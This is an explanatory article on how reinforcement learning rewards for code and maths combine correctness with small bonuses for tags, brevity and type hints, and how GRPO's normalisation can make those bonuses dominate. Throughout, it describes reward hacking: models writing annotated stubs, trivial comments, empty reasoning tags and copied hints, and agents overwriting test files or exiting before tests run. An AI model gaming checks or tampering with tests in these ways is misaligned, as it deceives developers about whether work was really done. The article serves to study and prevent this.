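# Format, brevity and type-hint bonuses in reinforcement learning for code and maths, and how models game them

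## How rewards for code and maths are built from several terms

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try something, giving it a numerical score (the reward) and making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding agents, usually apply it after a model has learned to imitate a great deal of text. It suits code and mathematics unusually well because a computer can check the work by running a program against tests or comparing a final number with the known answer. Developers seldom use that check alone. They also add small bonuses for features they associate with good answers, such as tidy tags, brevity or type hints, and a model can learn to earn these bonuses without writing better code or doing better mathematics.

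### One step of training

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. A *completion* is one full answer from the policy. Most work on small bonuses uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the model DeepSeekMath.

A step of GRPO starts from a prompt, say a word problem whose answer is 12. The trainer samples a group of completions for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model of that name, used groups of 16 and 32 questions at a time, so each step drew on 512 completions. A reward function then gives every completion a number $r_i$, and GRPO turns that number into an *advantage*, which is how far the completion lies above or below its own group:

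$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the group has eight completions, two of them correct, and the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation (dividing by eight, not seven) is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct completion therefore has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of completions with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest, and a clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how good an answer is. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of replication attempts, explains that GRPO saves memory by dropping this second model and using the group's average reward instead.

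The advantage is computed for the whole completion, so every token (a word or piece of a word) in a correct answer gets the same advantage of 1.73, including those in digressions and stray formatting. Only reward differences within the group matter. If all eight completions are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

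### What the bonuses are for

Small models working on hard problems often get every completion in a group wrong. A model that solves a given problem once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups of eight, and all sixteen in about 85% of groups of sixteen. Zhang and colleagues describe rewards in practice as highly sparse, which makes each update a noisy estimate of the right direction. A bonus for something easier than the right answer, such as well-formed tags, makes the advantages in an all-wrong group nonzero when only some of the completions earn it. A course article from Daily Dose of DS gives the usual intuition that the model learns structure first, after which its occasional correct answers become detectable.

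A program has to find the answer to a maths problem before it can check it, so DeepSeek required the final answer in a specified place, such as a box. *GRPO Llama-1B* (Brown, 2025), a short public script for training small models on school maths problems, compares the text between the answer tags with the known answer character by character, so "12 pens" earns nothing when the known answer is "12". One person who ran the script with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reported zero reward at each of about 30 steps because the model did not format its answers correctly; a 3-billion-parameter model did better. This is one anecdote from a very short run, but it illustrates that a bonus can only help a model that already earns it occasionally.

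Developers may also reward brevity because they pay for every token a model writes, and training on correctness alone tends to produce long answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained purely by reinforcement learning, kept lengthening its reasoning throughout the run, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The extra length seems to have been useful, since both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. A brevity bonus therefore discourages long reasoning that may be improving accuracy.

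Finally, unit tests don't measure readability, so a function earns the same reward from them whether its variables have clear names or names like `x1` and `x2`. DeepSeek had a similar problem with the prose of R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. For the later model, R1, the company added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly lowered performance, but that DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the more readable text.

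### DeepSeek-R1's two-term reward

For R1-Zero the reward had two parts:

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy term is a *correctness reward*, which checks whether the model solved the task. For maths, it compares the boxed answer with the known one, and for competition programming, it runs the code against a fixed set of test cases. The format term rewards the model for putting its reasoning between "think" tags. DeepSeek gave both terms the same weight. It did not use a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs, so the whole reward consists of rules that a programmer can read.

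R1-Zero's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which made the recipe attractive. This is weak evidence for the equal weights, because one run cannot separate the effect of the format term from everything else. The starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, also has 671 billion parameters, whereas most published experiments on small bonuses use models of 0.5 to 7 billion. A large model that learns to use the tags quickly may be much less sensitive to the size of the format reward.

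The pattern of combining accuracy and format rewards spread anyway. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which gives recipes for reproducing published methods, lists two functions for this one, `accuracy_reward` and `format_reward`. The *Reward Function* page in the documentation for Swift, another training library, lists five built-in rules: accuracy and format, which it attributes to DeepSeek-R1, and three that concern length and repetition. In the replications that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, the accuracy and format terms each typically give 1 for success and 0 or −1 for failure. But the survey also reports that one replication project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, found that a well-designed prompt and an accuracy reward were enough for models to learn the format quickly.

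Some libraries give format much less weight. In NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards*, a function that checks format and accuracy on a multimodal reasoning task has a default format score of 0.1. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) explains that format weights are small because format checks make verification possible but don't establish that anything is correct.

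### The common bonuses

A *heuristic bonus* is a small reward for a surface feature that a designer thinks goes with good answers. The table gives one plausible rule for each common bonus. The tag rule comes from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, and the integer rule comes from Brown. The code-fence check follows a pattern in *Source code for maxent_grpo.rewards.basic*, from the small GRPO library maxent-grpo. The length rule is the "soft overlong" penalty from the DAPO training method, with the settings that Hugging Face lists for it. The 0.2 for code fences and the amounts for type hints, linter scores and comments are only illustrations.

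| Feature | A plausible rule | What the designer hopes to get |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | 1.0 if the completion is a reasoning block followed by an answer block, otherwise 0 | Visible reasoning, and an answer that a program can find |
| Code fence | 0.2 if the completion contains a fenced block of Python | Code that a program can extract and run |
| Integer answer | 0.5 if the extracted answer consists only of digits | A bare number with no units or prose |
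| Length | 0 up to 16,384 tokens, then falling in a straight line to −1 at 20,480 | Cheaper answers, and fewer that run out of room |
| Type hints | 0.5 × the share of parameters and return values that have a hint | Code that is easier to read and to check |
| Linter score | Pylint's score out of 10, divided by 10, with negative scores counted as 0 | Fewer faults of style and fewer simple mistakes |
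| Comments | 0.05 for each comment line, up to 0.25 | Code that explains itself |

A type hint is an optional note in Python code that gives the expected type of a parameter or return value. Pylint is a linter, or static analyser, that reports faults in code without running it.

These rules all take little compute to run, but a completion with a wrong answer can earn every bonus in the table that applies to its task. The rules are also cruder than their names suggest. For example, the integer rule rewards any string of digits and rejects −3 and 2.5, so when the correct answer is negative or fractional, a wrong answer written only in digits would earn the bonus and the correct one would not.

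### From a list of functions to an unweighted sum

Few designers sit down and decide that tags should be worth as much as a correct answer. The weights tend to arrive by default. TRL, the widely used training library that Hugging Face maintains, accepts a list of reward functions, calls each one on every completion and adds up the results. A separate setting, `reward_weights`, takes one multiplier per function. Hugging Face gives its default as `None`, which means a weight of 1.0 for every function. In symbols, with $K$ functions,

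$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, r_k, \qquad w_k = 1 \text{ unless the user sets it.}$$

This is an *unweighted sum*, in which every term enters at its own scale. The values that each function returns therefore act as the weights, and they are set in separate pieces of code that different people may have written at different times. If one function returns 1.0 for a correct answer and another returns 1.0 for matching a pattern of tags, the two count equally, whether or not anyone intended it.

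Brown's script shows the arithmetic in a real case. It passes five functions to TRL and sets no weights:

- 2.0 for the correct answer
- 0.5 for an answer made only of digits
- 0.5 for tags in exactly the prescribed layout
- 0.5 for tags in a looser layout
- up to 0.5 for the individual tags, at 0.125 each, with a small deduction for text after the last one

Brown clearly considered scale, since the reward for correctness is four times as large as any other single term. But the four other terms together can also add 2.0. Three of them reward the same tags at different levels of strictness. This sensibly lets a small model earn partial reward before it gets the whole layout right, but it also counts format three times.

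A user asked Brown why the script did not put all the rewards into one function. Brown answered that separate functions make it possible to log each reward, which helps with debugging, and that merging them should not change the training. This is true if the single function returns the same total. By default, TRL adds the rewards for each completion and computes the advantage from the sum, without using how much each term contributed. It divides by the standard deviation after adding the rewards, which can turn a small bonus into a large advantage when the completions in a group differ only in that bonus.

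Weighting the terms would help, but Ichihara and Jinnai point out in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks* that GRPO with several rewards needs its weights chosen in advance, and that a poor balance can leave a model overfitted to one objective or undertrained on another. They tested on advertising copy, where no term is obviously the most important. In code and maths, correctness is, but *Right in the Right Way* (2026) notes that a plain sum does not explicitly prioritise it.

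### The penalty for drifting, and what its absence removes

The original GRPO objective contains one more term, which has nothing to do with the task. It is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this training began. The penalty is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$:

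$$\beta \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 \right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a completion under the current policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference. The bracket is zero when the two are equal and about 1.4 when the completion is ten times as likely under the current policy as under the reference.

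TRL sets $\beta = 0$ by default, which removes the KL penalty. The library then never loads the reference model, which saves memory and time. Hugging Face justifies the default by citing several studies that found the penalty inessential for GRPO. However, the penalty is the only part of the objective that refers to the starting model. Clipping still limits each update, but many small updates can take the policy far from the starting model if that increases the reward. Suppose the starting model explained its code clearly and the reward ignores explanations. The penalty would discourage the policy from dropping them. If the penalty is removed, nothing in the objective discourages this, and a brevity bonus would encourage it.

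This default does little harm. DeepSeek used $\beta = 0.001$, at which the tenfold change above incurs a penalty of 0.0014, compared with advantages of around 1. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the policy over a run of 10,400 steps. A penalty that small will not stop a model from exploiting an easy bonus once it has found one. A much larger penalty might, but it would also limit the improvement that the training is meant to produce.

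### Proxy gaming

*Proxy gaming*, also known as reward hacking, means scoring well on a measure of quality without producing the quality the designer wanted. For example, a model can earn a bonus for comments by writing "add one to i" above the line `i = i + 1`, even though the comment doesn't help readers.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect. A language model has to replace every digit in a string according to a rule. The checker looks only at the last pair of digits, and the prompt contains a hint whose last pair is correct, so copying the hint in the required format earns the same reward as a full solution. Because the true answers are known, the experimenters could plot the reward and the real success rate separately. A designer who has only the reward curve cannot do this. Detecting proxy gaming always requires an *independent measure*,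 a test of quality that is not part of the reward.

Copying the hint does not alter the checker, which runs exactly as its author wrote it but rewards something the author did not want. A coding agent may also attack the test harness, the software that runs a model's code and records the result, by overwriting the test file or making the process exit before the tests run. These attacks call for security measures such as isolation and file permissions. Isolation will not fix a comment bonus, because a model can exploit the bonus without tampering with any software.

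Whether a model has gamed a format bonus sometimes depends on what the designer wanted. Another user of Brown's script trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its formatting went from poor to nearly perfect, but it scored 73.24% on the test problems, almost exactly the figure its makers had published before this training. The bonuses worked if the tags were meant to help a program find the answer, but if reasoning inside tags was supposed to produce more right answers, the model earned the bonuses without that improvement.

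## Calculating what an unweighted sum prefers

A designer can learn a good deal about an unweighted sum before training anything, by writing down a few completions that a model might plausibly produce and adding up what each would earn. Take an invented task: write a Python function that receives a day's bookings and returns the free slots. The reward has four terms, each with a weight of 1:

- tests: 1 if the code passes every unit test, otherwise 0
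- fence: 1 if the code sits in a fenced block, otherwise 0
- brevity: 1 minus the number of lines divided by 50
- hints: the share of the signature (the parameters and the return value) that has type hints

| Completion | Tests | Fence | Brevity | Hints | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, 40 lines, no hints | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.20 | −0.34 |
| B: two-line stub, fully annotated | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 2.96 | +0.74 |
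| C: correct, 40 lines, fully annotated | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 3.20 | +1.08 |
| D: wrong, 30 lines, no hints | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.40 | −1.48 |

B is a stub, meaning a placeholder with the right signature and no working body:

```python
def free_slots(bookings: list, day: str) -> list:
    return None
```

A static analyser would object that `None` is not a list, but the hint term only counts whether the hints are there.

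The last column is calculated by treating the four completions as one GRPO group. Their mean reward is 2.44 and the standard deviation is about 0.705, so A, which scores 0.24 below the mean, has an advantage of −0.34. The update therefore makes the stub more likely and a correct program less likely. If the tests were the only reward, A and C would each have an advantage of +1, and B and D would each have −1.

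A scores 0.5 above the group's average on the test term because it passes the tests, and 0.5 below on the hint term because it has no hints. These cancel, so A's overall shortfall is the 0.24 it loses on length. The fence has no effect because it is a *saturated term*, one that nearly every completion already earns in full, so it raises the mean as much as it raises each reward.

A's advantage also depends on the rest of its group. It is +1.73 when the other three programs are copies of D and −1.73 when they are copies of B. So even if the reward function doesn't change, a run can reinforce plain correct programs at first and discourage them later, once stubs have become common.

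### The dominance condition

How large must the correctness reward be for a correct answer always to outrank a wrong one? Let $w$ be its weight, and let each bonus $b_k$ have a weight $w_k$ and lie between a lowest value $l_k$ and a highest value $u_k$. The worst-placed correct completion earns $w + \sum_k w_k l_k$. The best-placed wrong one earns $\sum_k w_k u_k$. The first exceeds the second when

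$$w > \sum_k w_k (u_k - l_k)$$

A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one if the correctness weight exceeds the sum of the bonuses' ranges, each multiplied by its weight. The condition is also necessary if a correct answer can receive the lowest possible bonuses and a wrong answer the highest.

The example fails badly. Its brevity term has no lower bound (a 200-line program earns −3), so no finite correctness weight would be enough. Even an annotated correct program scores below the stub once it exceeds 52 lines. If the designer keeps the brevity term from going below zero, its range is 0.98, since a one-line program earns 0.98. The other two bonuses each have a range of 1, so the ranges sum to 2.98, against a correctness weight of 1. If the grader takes its code from the fence, an unfenced program can't pass, so every correct program earns the fence bonus and the relevant sum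 falls to 1.98, which is still almost twice the correctness weight.

Two easy changes put A ahead of B. Raising the correctness weight to 3 gives A 4.2 and leaves B at 2.96. Multiplying each bonus by 0.1 instead gives A 1.12 and B 0.296. Gating, which adds a bonus only when the answer is correct, keeps A ahead at any weight as long as no bonus is negative.

Two of the rewards already described can give a correct answer with no bonuses the same score as a wrong answer with all of them. Under DeepSeek's equal weights for R1-Zero, a correct answer without tags ties with a wrong answer inside them if each term is either 0 or 1. The bonuses in Brown's script can together match the reward for correctness, but a correct answer to a school problem is usually a whole number, so it also gets the bonus for digits and scores higher than a wrong answer with every bonus.

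### Why the condition is not enough on hard problems

The dominance condition compares finished answers, but a policy chooses between writing a stub and making an attempt at a correct program that may fail.

Suppose the policy can write the two-line stub or attempt a 40-line annotated program that passes with probability $p$. On average the attempt earns $p + 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.2 + p$, and the stub always earns 2.96. The attempt is worth more only if $p$ exceeds 0.76. With each bonus weighted 0.1, the attempt earns $0.22 + p$ and the stub 0.296, so the threshold falls to 7.6%. In general,

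$$p > \frac{1}{w} \sum_k w_k \left( b_k^{\text{stub}} - b_k^{\text{attempt}} \right)$$

A weight of 0.1 easily satisfies the dominance condition (0.298 against 1), but the stub still has the higher expected reward on a problem that the model solves one time in twenty. If the model doesn't annotate its attempts, the break-even success rate at that weight rises to 17.6%, and at a weight of 1 the stub earns more than even an attempt that is certain to succeed. To make an annotated attempt worthwhile at a 1% chance of success, the designer would have to lower the weight to about 0.013.

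Hard problems are the reason for doing reinforcement learning. A model that stops attempting them loses little measured accuracy at first, because it was solving few of them, but it also loses the occasional successes it could have learned from.

### How the standard deviation cancels the weight

The thresholds above assume that training follows expected reward. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and this changes the answer.

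Consider a group in which every completion fails the tests. The correctness reward is zero throughout, so each reward is just $\lambda b_i$, where $b_i$ is the completion's total bonus and $\lambda$ is the weight on the bonuses. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the equivalent result for groups whose answers all agree. Write $m$ for the mean bonus, $\sigma$ for its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ for the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The completion's reward lies $\lambda (b_i - m)$ above the mean, and GRPO divides this by $\lambda \sigma + \epsilon$. Cancelling $\lambda$ from top and bottom leaves

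$$A_i = \frac{b_i - m}{\sigma + \epsilon/\lambda}$$

The weight remains only in the term $\epsilon/\lambda$. In a group made up of B, D and failed versions of A and C, which earn bonuses of 1.2 and 2.2 respectively, the advantages are +1.46 for the stub, +0.37 for the failed annotated program, −0.77 for D and −1.06 for the failed program without hints. They are the same at weights of 1 and 0.1, and practically the same at 0.001. With Gwak and Ritter's $\epsilon$ of one millionth, the advantages would halve only if the designer cut the weight to about 0.0000014.

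So when every completion in a group fails, a bonus that looks negligible beside the correctness reward still has its full effect on training. If one of eight failed completions has a bonus of 0.001 and the other seven have none, its advantage is 2.65, the same as a single correct answer gets in a group of eight under a correctness reward.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for a reward of 0 or 1 that $k$ of $G$ completions earn, the GRPO update from one prompt equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average direction that favours the earners and the average direction that favours the rest. The proof assumes the first step after sampling and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. Because the bonus's weight cancels, the formula also covers a group where every completion fails and the only bonus is yes-or-no.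 If half of eight failed programs have type hints, the multiplier is 0.5. If one program in eight is correct and there are no bonuses, it is 0.33. The multiplier does not depend on whether the reward is for correctness or for type hints, though the size of the actual update also depends on how different the two sets of completions are.

Groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong are common. Bay and Yearick used the Big-Math collection of 215,608 problems, each of which the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be unanimous, as would 32% of groups of sixteen. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. The model learns nothing from unanimous groups if the reward depends only on correctness, but if the reward includes a bonus, it learns from them to earn the bonus.

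In all-correct groups this may be what the designer wanted, since it is reasonable to reinforce a shorter or better annotated correct program. The problem is the all-wrong groups, which raise the chance of success an attempt needs to be worthwhile. For example, in a group of four stubs and four annotated 40-line attempts, we can calculate how likely an attempt must be to succeed for the attempts' advantages to add up, on average, to more than zero.

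| Weight on each bonus | Threshold without the division | Threshold with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 0.76% | 25% |

With the division, the threshold stops falling at about 25%, however small the weight. This is because at a 5% chance of success, all four attempts fail in 81% of groups, and in each of those groups every stub has an advantage of +1 and every attempt −1, whatever the bonus is worth. The other groups favour the attempts, but there are too few of them to outweigh this. With one stub and seven attempts in a group, the limit is about 22%, so stubs don't have to be common for the update to favour them.

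In groups that contain both right and wrong answers, the weight does not cancel and a small bonus stays small relative to correctness, but the spread of each term still matters. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO's advantage on summed rewards depends most on the terms with the highest variance. In the four-completion example, tests and hints each have a variance of 0.25, and brevity has about 0.10. If the model solves a problem only 5% of the time, the variance of the test term drops to about 0.05, while that of the hint term stays at 0.25 if half the completions are annotated. Separate normalisation addresses this imbalance by computing an advantage for each term before adding them, as *DVAO* (2026) describes for the method GDPO.

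Some experimental evidence suggests that the magnification can damage a run. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend lists of items, with a reward equal to the fraction of people who named an item. When one list in a group contains an item that one person out of 40 named, and the other lists contain nothing anyone named, that item produces as large an advantage as one that all 40 named. A run on the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. The paper treats this as a worst case. A 2-billion-parameter model with a control on length trained normally under the same kind of reward, so the division alone may not have caused the failure.

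### What changes without the division

The variant Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. At a bonus weight of 0.1, this lowers the stub's advantage in the all-fail group above from 1.46 to 0.10. A lone correct answer in a group of eight, with no bonuses, has an advantage of 0.875. The weights therefore have the relative effect the designer intended, and the thresholds in the middle column of the table apply.

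Removing the division does not correct a sum whose weights were wrong. In the original group of four, the advantages without the division are −0.24, +0.52, +0.76 and −1.04, so the update still favours the stub over A. Small advantages can also add up. If a model fails nearly every group for a long stretch, the same small push repeats at every step. Adam, the optimiser that most trainers use, also scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which can restore part of the bonus's lost strength.

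Dropping the division also has a drawback, because it gives less weight to very easy and very hard problems. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a policy that had one adjustable number, and the hardest quarter reached a mean solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation included no bonuses, so it doesn't show which setting is better for a mixed reward. A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* found that its fractional reward kept improving under this scale, although the per-group scale did better on the 2-billion-parameter model.

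Experiments on real language models suggest that the choice matters most when rewards are dense and noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when a learned model supplied the scores, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths problems for 80 steps. Without the division, and with a constant in place of the usual length normalisation, the model reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard method. That gap is about as large as the difference between runs. A reward sum that includes line counts and hint shares is much closer to the dense case.

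### The shaping theorem

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a result about when extra rewards are safe in reinforcement learning. It concerns *reward shaping*, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on each lap.

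The remedy is to give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and to pay only for changes in it. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ the extra reward is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. A lap that returns to its starting point now earns nothing when $\gamma = 1$, because the gains on the way out equal the losses on the way back.

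For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. Adding up the extra rewards over a completion of $N$ tokens, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows, only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

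The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so it can't affect the choice between completions. The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ can, because it depends on what the model wrote. The terminal condition therefore requires every final state to have zero potential. Grześ gives a small counterexample with two end states, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and one worth 100 with a potential of 10. If $\gamma = 1$, reaching the worthless state earns 1,000 and reaching the good one earns 110.

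A bonus on the finished answer is the kind of reward the theorem rules out. The stub's 2.96 is a nonzero $\Phi(s_N)$ that no other term cancels. To put the hint bonus into the protected form, the trainer would add 1 to the reward when the model completed an annotated signature and subtract 1 when the program ended. A and C would then each total 1 from tests and hints together, and the stub would total 0. Protected shaping can help a model find correct programs, but it cannot make the model prefer annotated ones. A designer who wants hints for their own sake wants to change what is optimal, which protected shaping cannot do.

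Ordinary GRPO gives each completion a single advantage, so a bonus in the form the theorem protects would not even help with the search. Such a bonus adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to the total reward of every completion for the prompt, and subtracting the mean removes it. It could have an effect only under a training method that credits tokens separately. Any bonus that makes a difference in ordinary GRPO is therefore not covered by the theorem.

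*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) states that the potential form is necessary as well as sufficient. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that "necessary" here means that any bonus of another form changes the optimal policy in some task. Such a bonus may still do no harm in the task at hand. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used bonuses without this guarantee and notes that even a one-time bonus can change which course of action scores best. Yet in a grid world where an agent must find a key and open a door, such bonuses, revised after short trial runs, raised success from 2.3% to 97.6%. That gain helps explain why people add bonuses despite the theory, though the agents were small and the world was simple.

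The theorem also doesn't establish how long a learner will take to reach the best policy, or whether it will get there in a finite run. In theory the ideal potential is the value of each state under the optimal policy. Zou and colleagues show that with this choice the right action has an expected immediate reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so a learner can spot a mistake at once. But anyone who knew those values would have solved the task already. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for learners that keep a table of estimated values, shaping is equivalent to starting from different estimates, so how much time it saves or wastes depends on how good those estimates are. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, let a small, error-prone model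 supply the potential. Its errors slow the learning without changing the goal, whereas errors in a bonus on the finished answer can change the goal.

### When one reward can be gamed relative to another

Shaping theory asks whether a bonus changes the best policy. A stricter question is whether any improvement in the measured reward could make the true result worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put it formally. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

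$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that moving from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. Their main theorem covers any set of policies that includes a small continuous region, within which every probability can shift slightly in any direction. On such a set, a pair of rewards escapes hackability only if both rank all the policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary on the Alignment Forum, Skalse adds that policies close to a given starting policy are no exception, so a KL penalty offers no formal escape either.

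A proof by mixing conveys the idea. Suppose two rewards never conflict. They then share a best policy and a worst one, and flipping a weighted coin between the two produces every score in between. Compare any third policy with these mixtures. If it matches a 60% mixture on one reward and a 70% mixture on the other, a 65% mixture beats it on the first and loses to it on the second, which is a conflict. So it must match the same mixture on both, and the two rewards rank everything alike. (This version needs policies that can remember the coin flip; the published theorem does without it.)

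If correctness is the true reward and the sum is the proxy, the pair is hackable at every positive bonus weight. For example, at a weight of 0.1, a policy that always annotates its 40-line programs and gets 90% of them right earns 1.12, while one that never annotates and gets 91% right earns 1.03.

The dominance condition guarantees the right order only when comparing single completions to a single prompt. It can fail when comparing policies, because a policy can trade a slightly lower chance of being correct for a guaranteed bonus. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is some unhackable pair of reward functions that is neither identical nor trivial. Their cleaning robot example follows a rule similar to the dominance condition: a designer may leave details out of a reward as long as they matter less together than any single detail left in.

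For small bonuses the theorem is right but too coarse to be of much use, since it treats a loss of one correct answer in a million like a loss of all of them. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They suggest counting only losses above some threshold, and for a weighted sum that is easy to do. Let $c(\pi)$ be the share of correct answers under a policy and $R$ the summed ranges of the bonuses. If moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ does not lower the total reward, then

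$$c(\pi) - c(\pi') \le \frac{\lambda R}{w}$$

because the bonuses can make up for no more than $\lambda R$. In the example, with brevity stopped at zero, a weight of 0.1 allows a loss of at most 30 percentage points and a weight of 0.01 at most 3. Small weights therefore do offer real protection, provided that training follows the expected sum. Dividing by each group's standard deviation breaks that assumption. At a weight of 0.01, the half-stub group above favours giving up on a problem that the model solves one time in five, a loss of 20 points.

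### Bonuses that agree with correctness

A common reply is that none of this matters if the bonus correlates with correctness, because when annotated programs pass more often, rewarding type hints also rewards passing.

Some bonuses agree with correctness almost by construction. When the grader can only run fenced code, no program passes without a fence, so a policy loses nothing by learning to write one. Agreement that a designer has only observed is less reliable, because it describes completions the model produced before training.

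Suppose that half of a model's programs are annotated and that 60% of those pass, compared with 40% of the rest. Stubs make up one completion in a thousand, too few to change the correlation much. Training on the sum then makes stubs more common. Once they exceed 20% of all completions, annotated code passes less often than unannotated code, even though the model's serious attempts are as good as before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) allows for this in its definition of a proxy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, but the two can differ without limit on outputs that this policy rarely or never produces. The paper counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below that of the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this test is looser than the one Skalse and colleagues use.

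A bonus that agreed perfectly with correctness would only repeat it. A bonus can change the order of two completions only if they tie on the tests or if it favours the one that did worse on them. Breaking ties is sometimes valuable. Gwak and Ritter trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems, taking the majority answer as correct, and added a small bonus for completions whose uncertainty followed a certain pattern. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.08 points higher than with the majority reward alone. They gave the bonus only to completions that agreed with the majority, so a short evasive answer could not receive it unless it also gave the majority's answer.

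The case that a bonus is harmless is weakest for brevity. A model's shorter correct programs may well be better than its longer ones, but nearly all of the shortest texts it could write are wrong. The bonus favours these wrong texts on problems that the model seldom solves.

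## Writing a format bonus, and how models satisfy it without reasoning

A format bonus is easier to justify than a brevity bonus, because the grading program has to find an answer before it can mark it. But the usual checks are short text matches for the tags or box around an answer, and a model can produce those with very little inside.

### What the usual checks accept

The commonest check is a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes which strings count as a match. For a reasoning block followed by an answer block, it might read:

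```
<reasoning>.*?</reasoning>\s*<answer>.*?</answer>
```

The symbols `.*?` match any run of characters, including none, so an empty reasoning block followed by a guess matches as well as a page of working. In Python, the dot does not match a line break unless the programmer sets a flag. Without the flag, this pattern rewards reasoning on a single line but not a solution that runs over several.

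The other common checks have similar gaps.

| Check | What it accepts by accident | What it refuses by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tags, with credit for each | Tags in the wrong order, or with nothing between them | Sound reasoning that happens to mention a tag, if each may appear only once |
| Boxed answer | A box around a guess | "The answer is 5", written as plain text |
| Integer-only answer | Any string of digits | "1,800" or "12 pens" |

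A model can also pass the integer check without using any tags if the code that extracts the answer returns the whole completion when it finds none, as a simple string split does. A completion of just "7" then earns the bonus.

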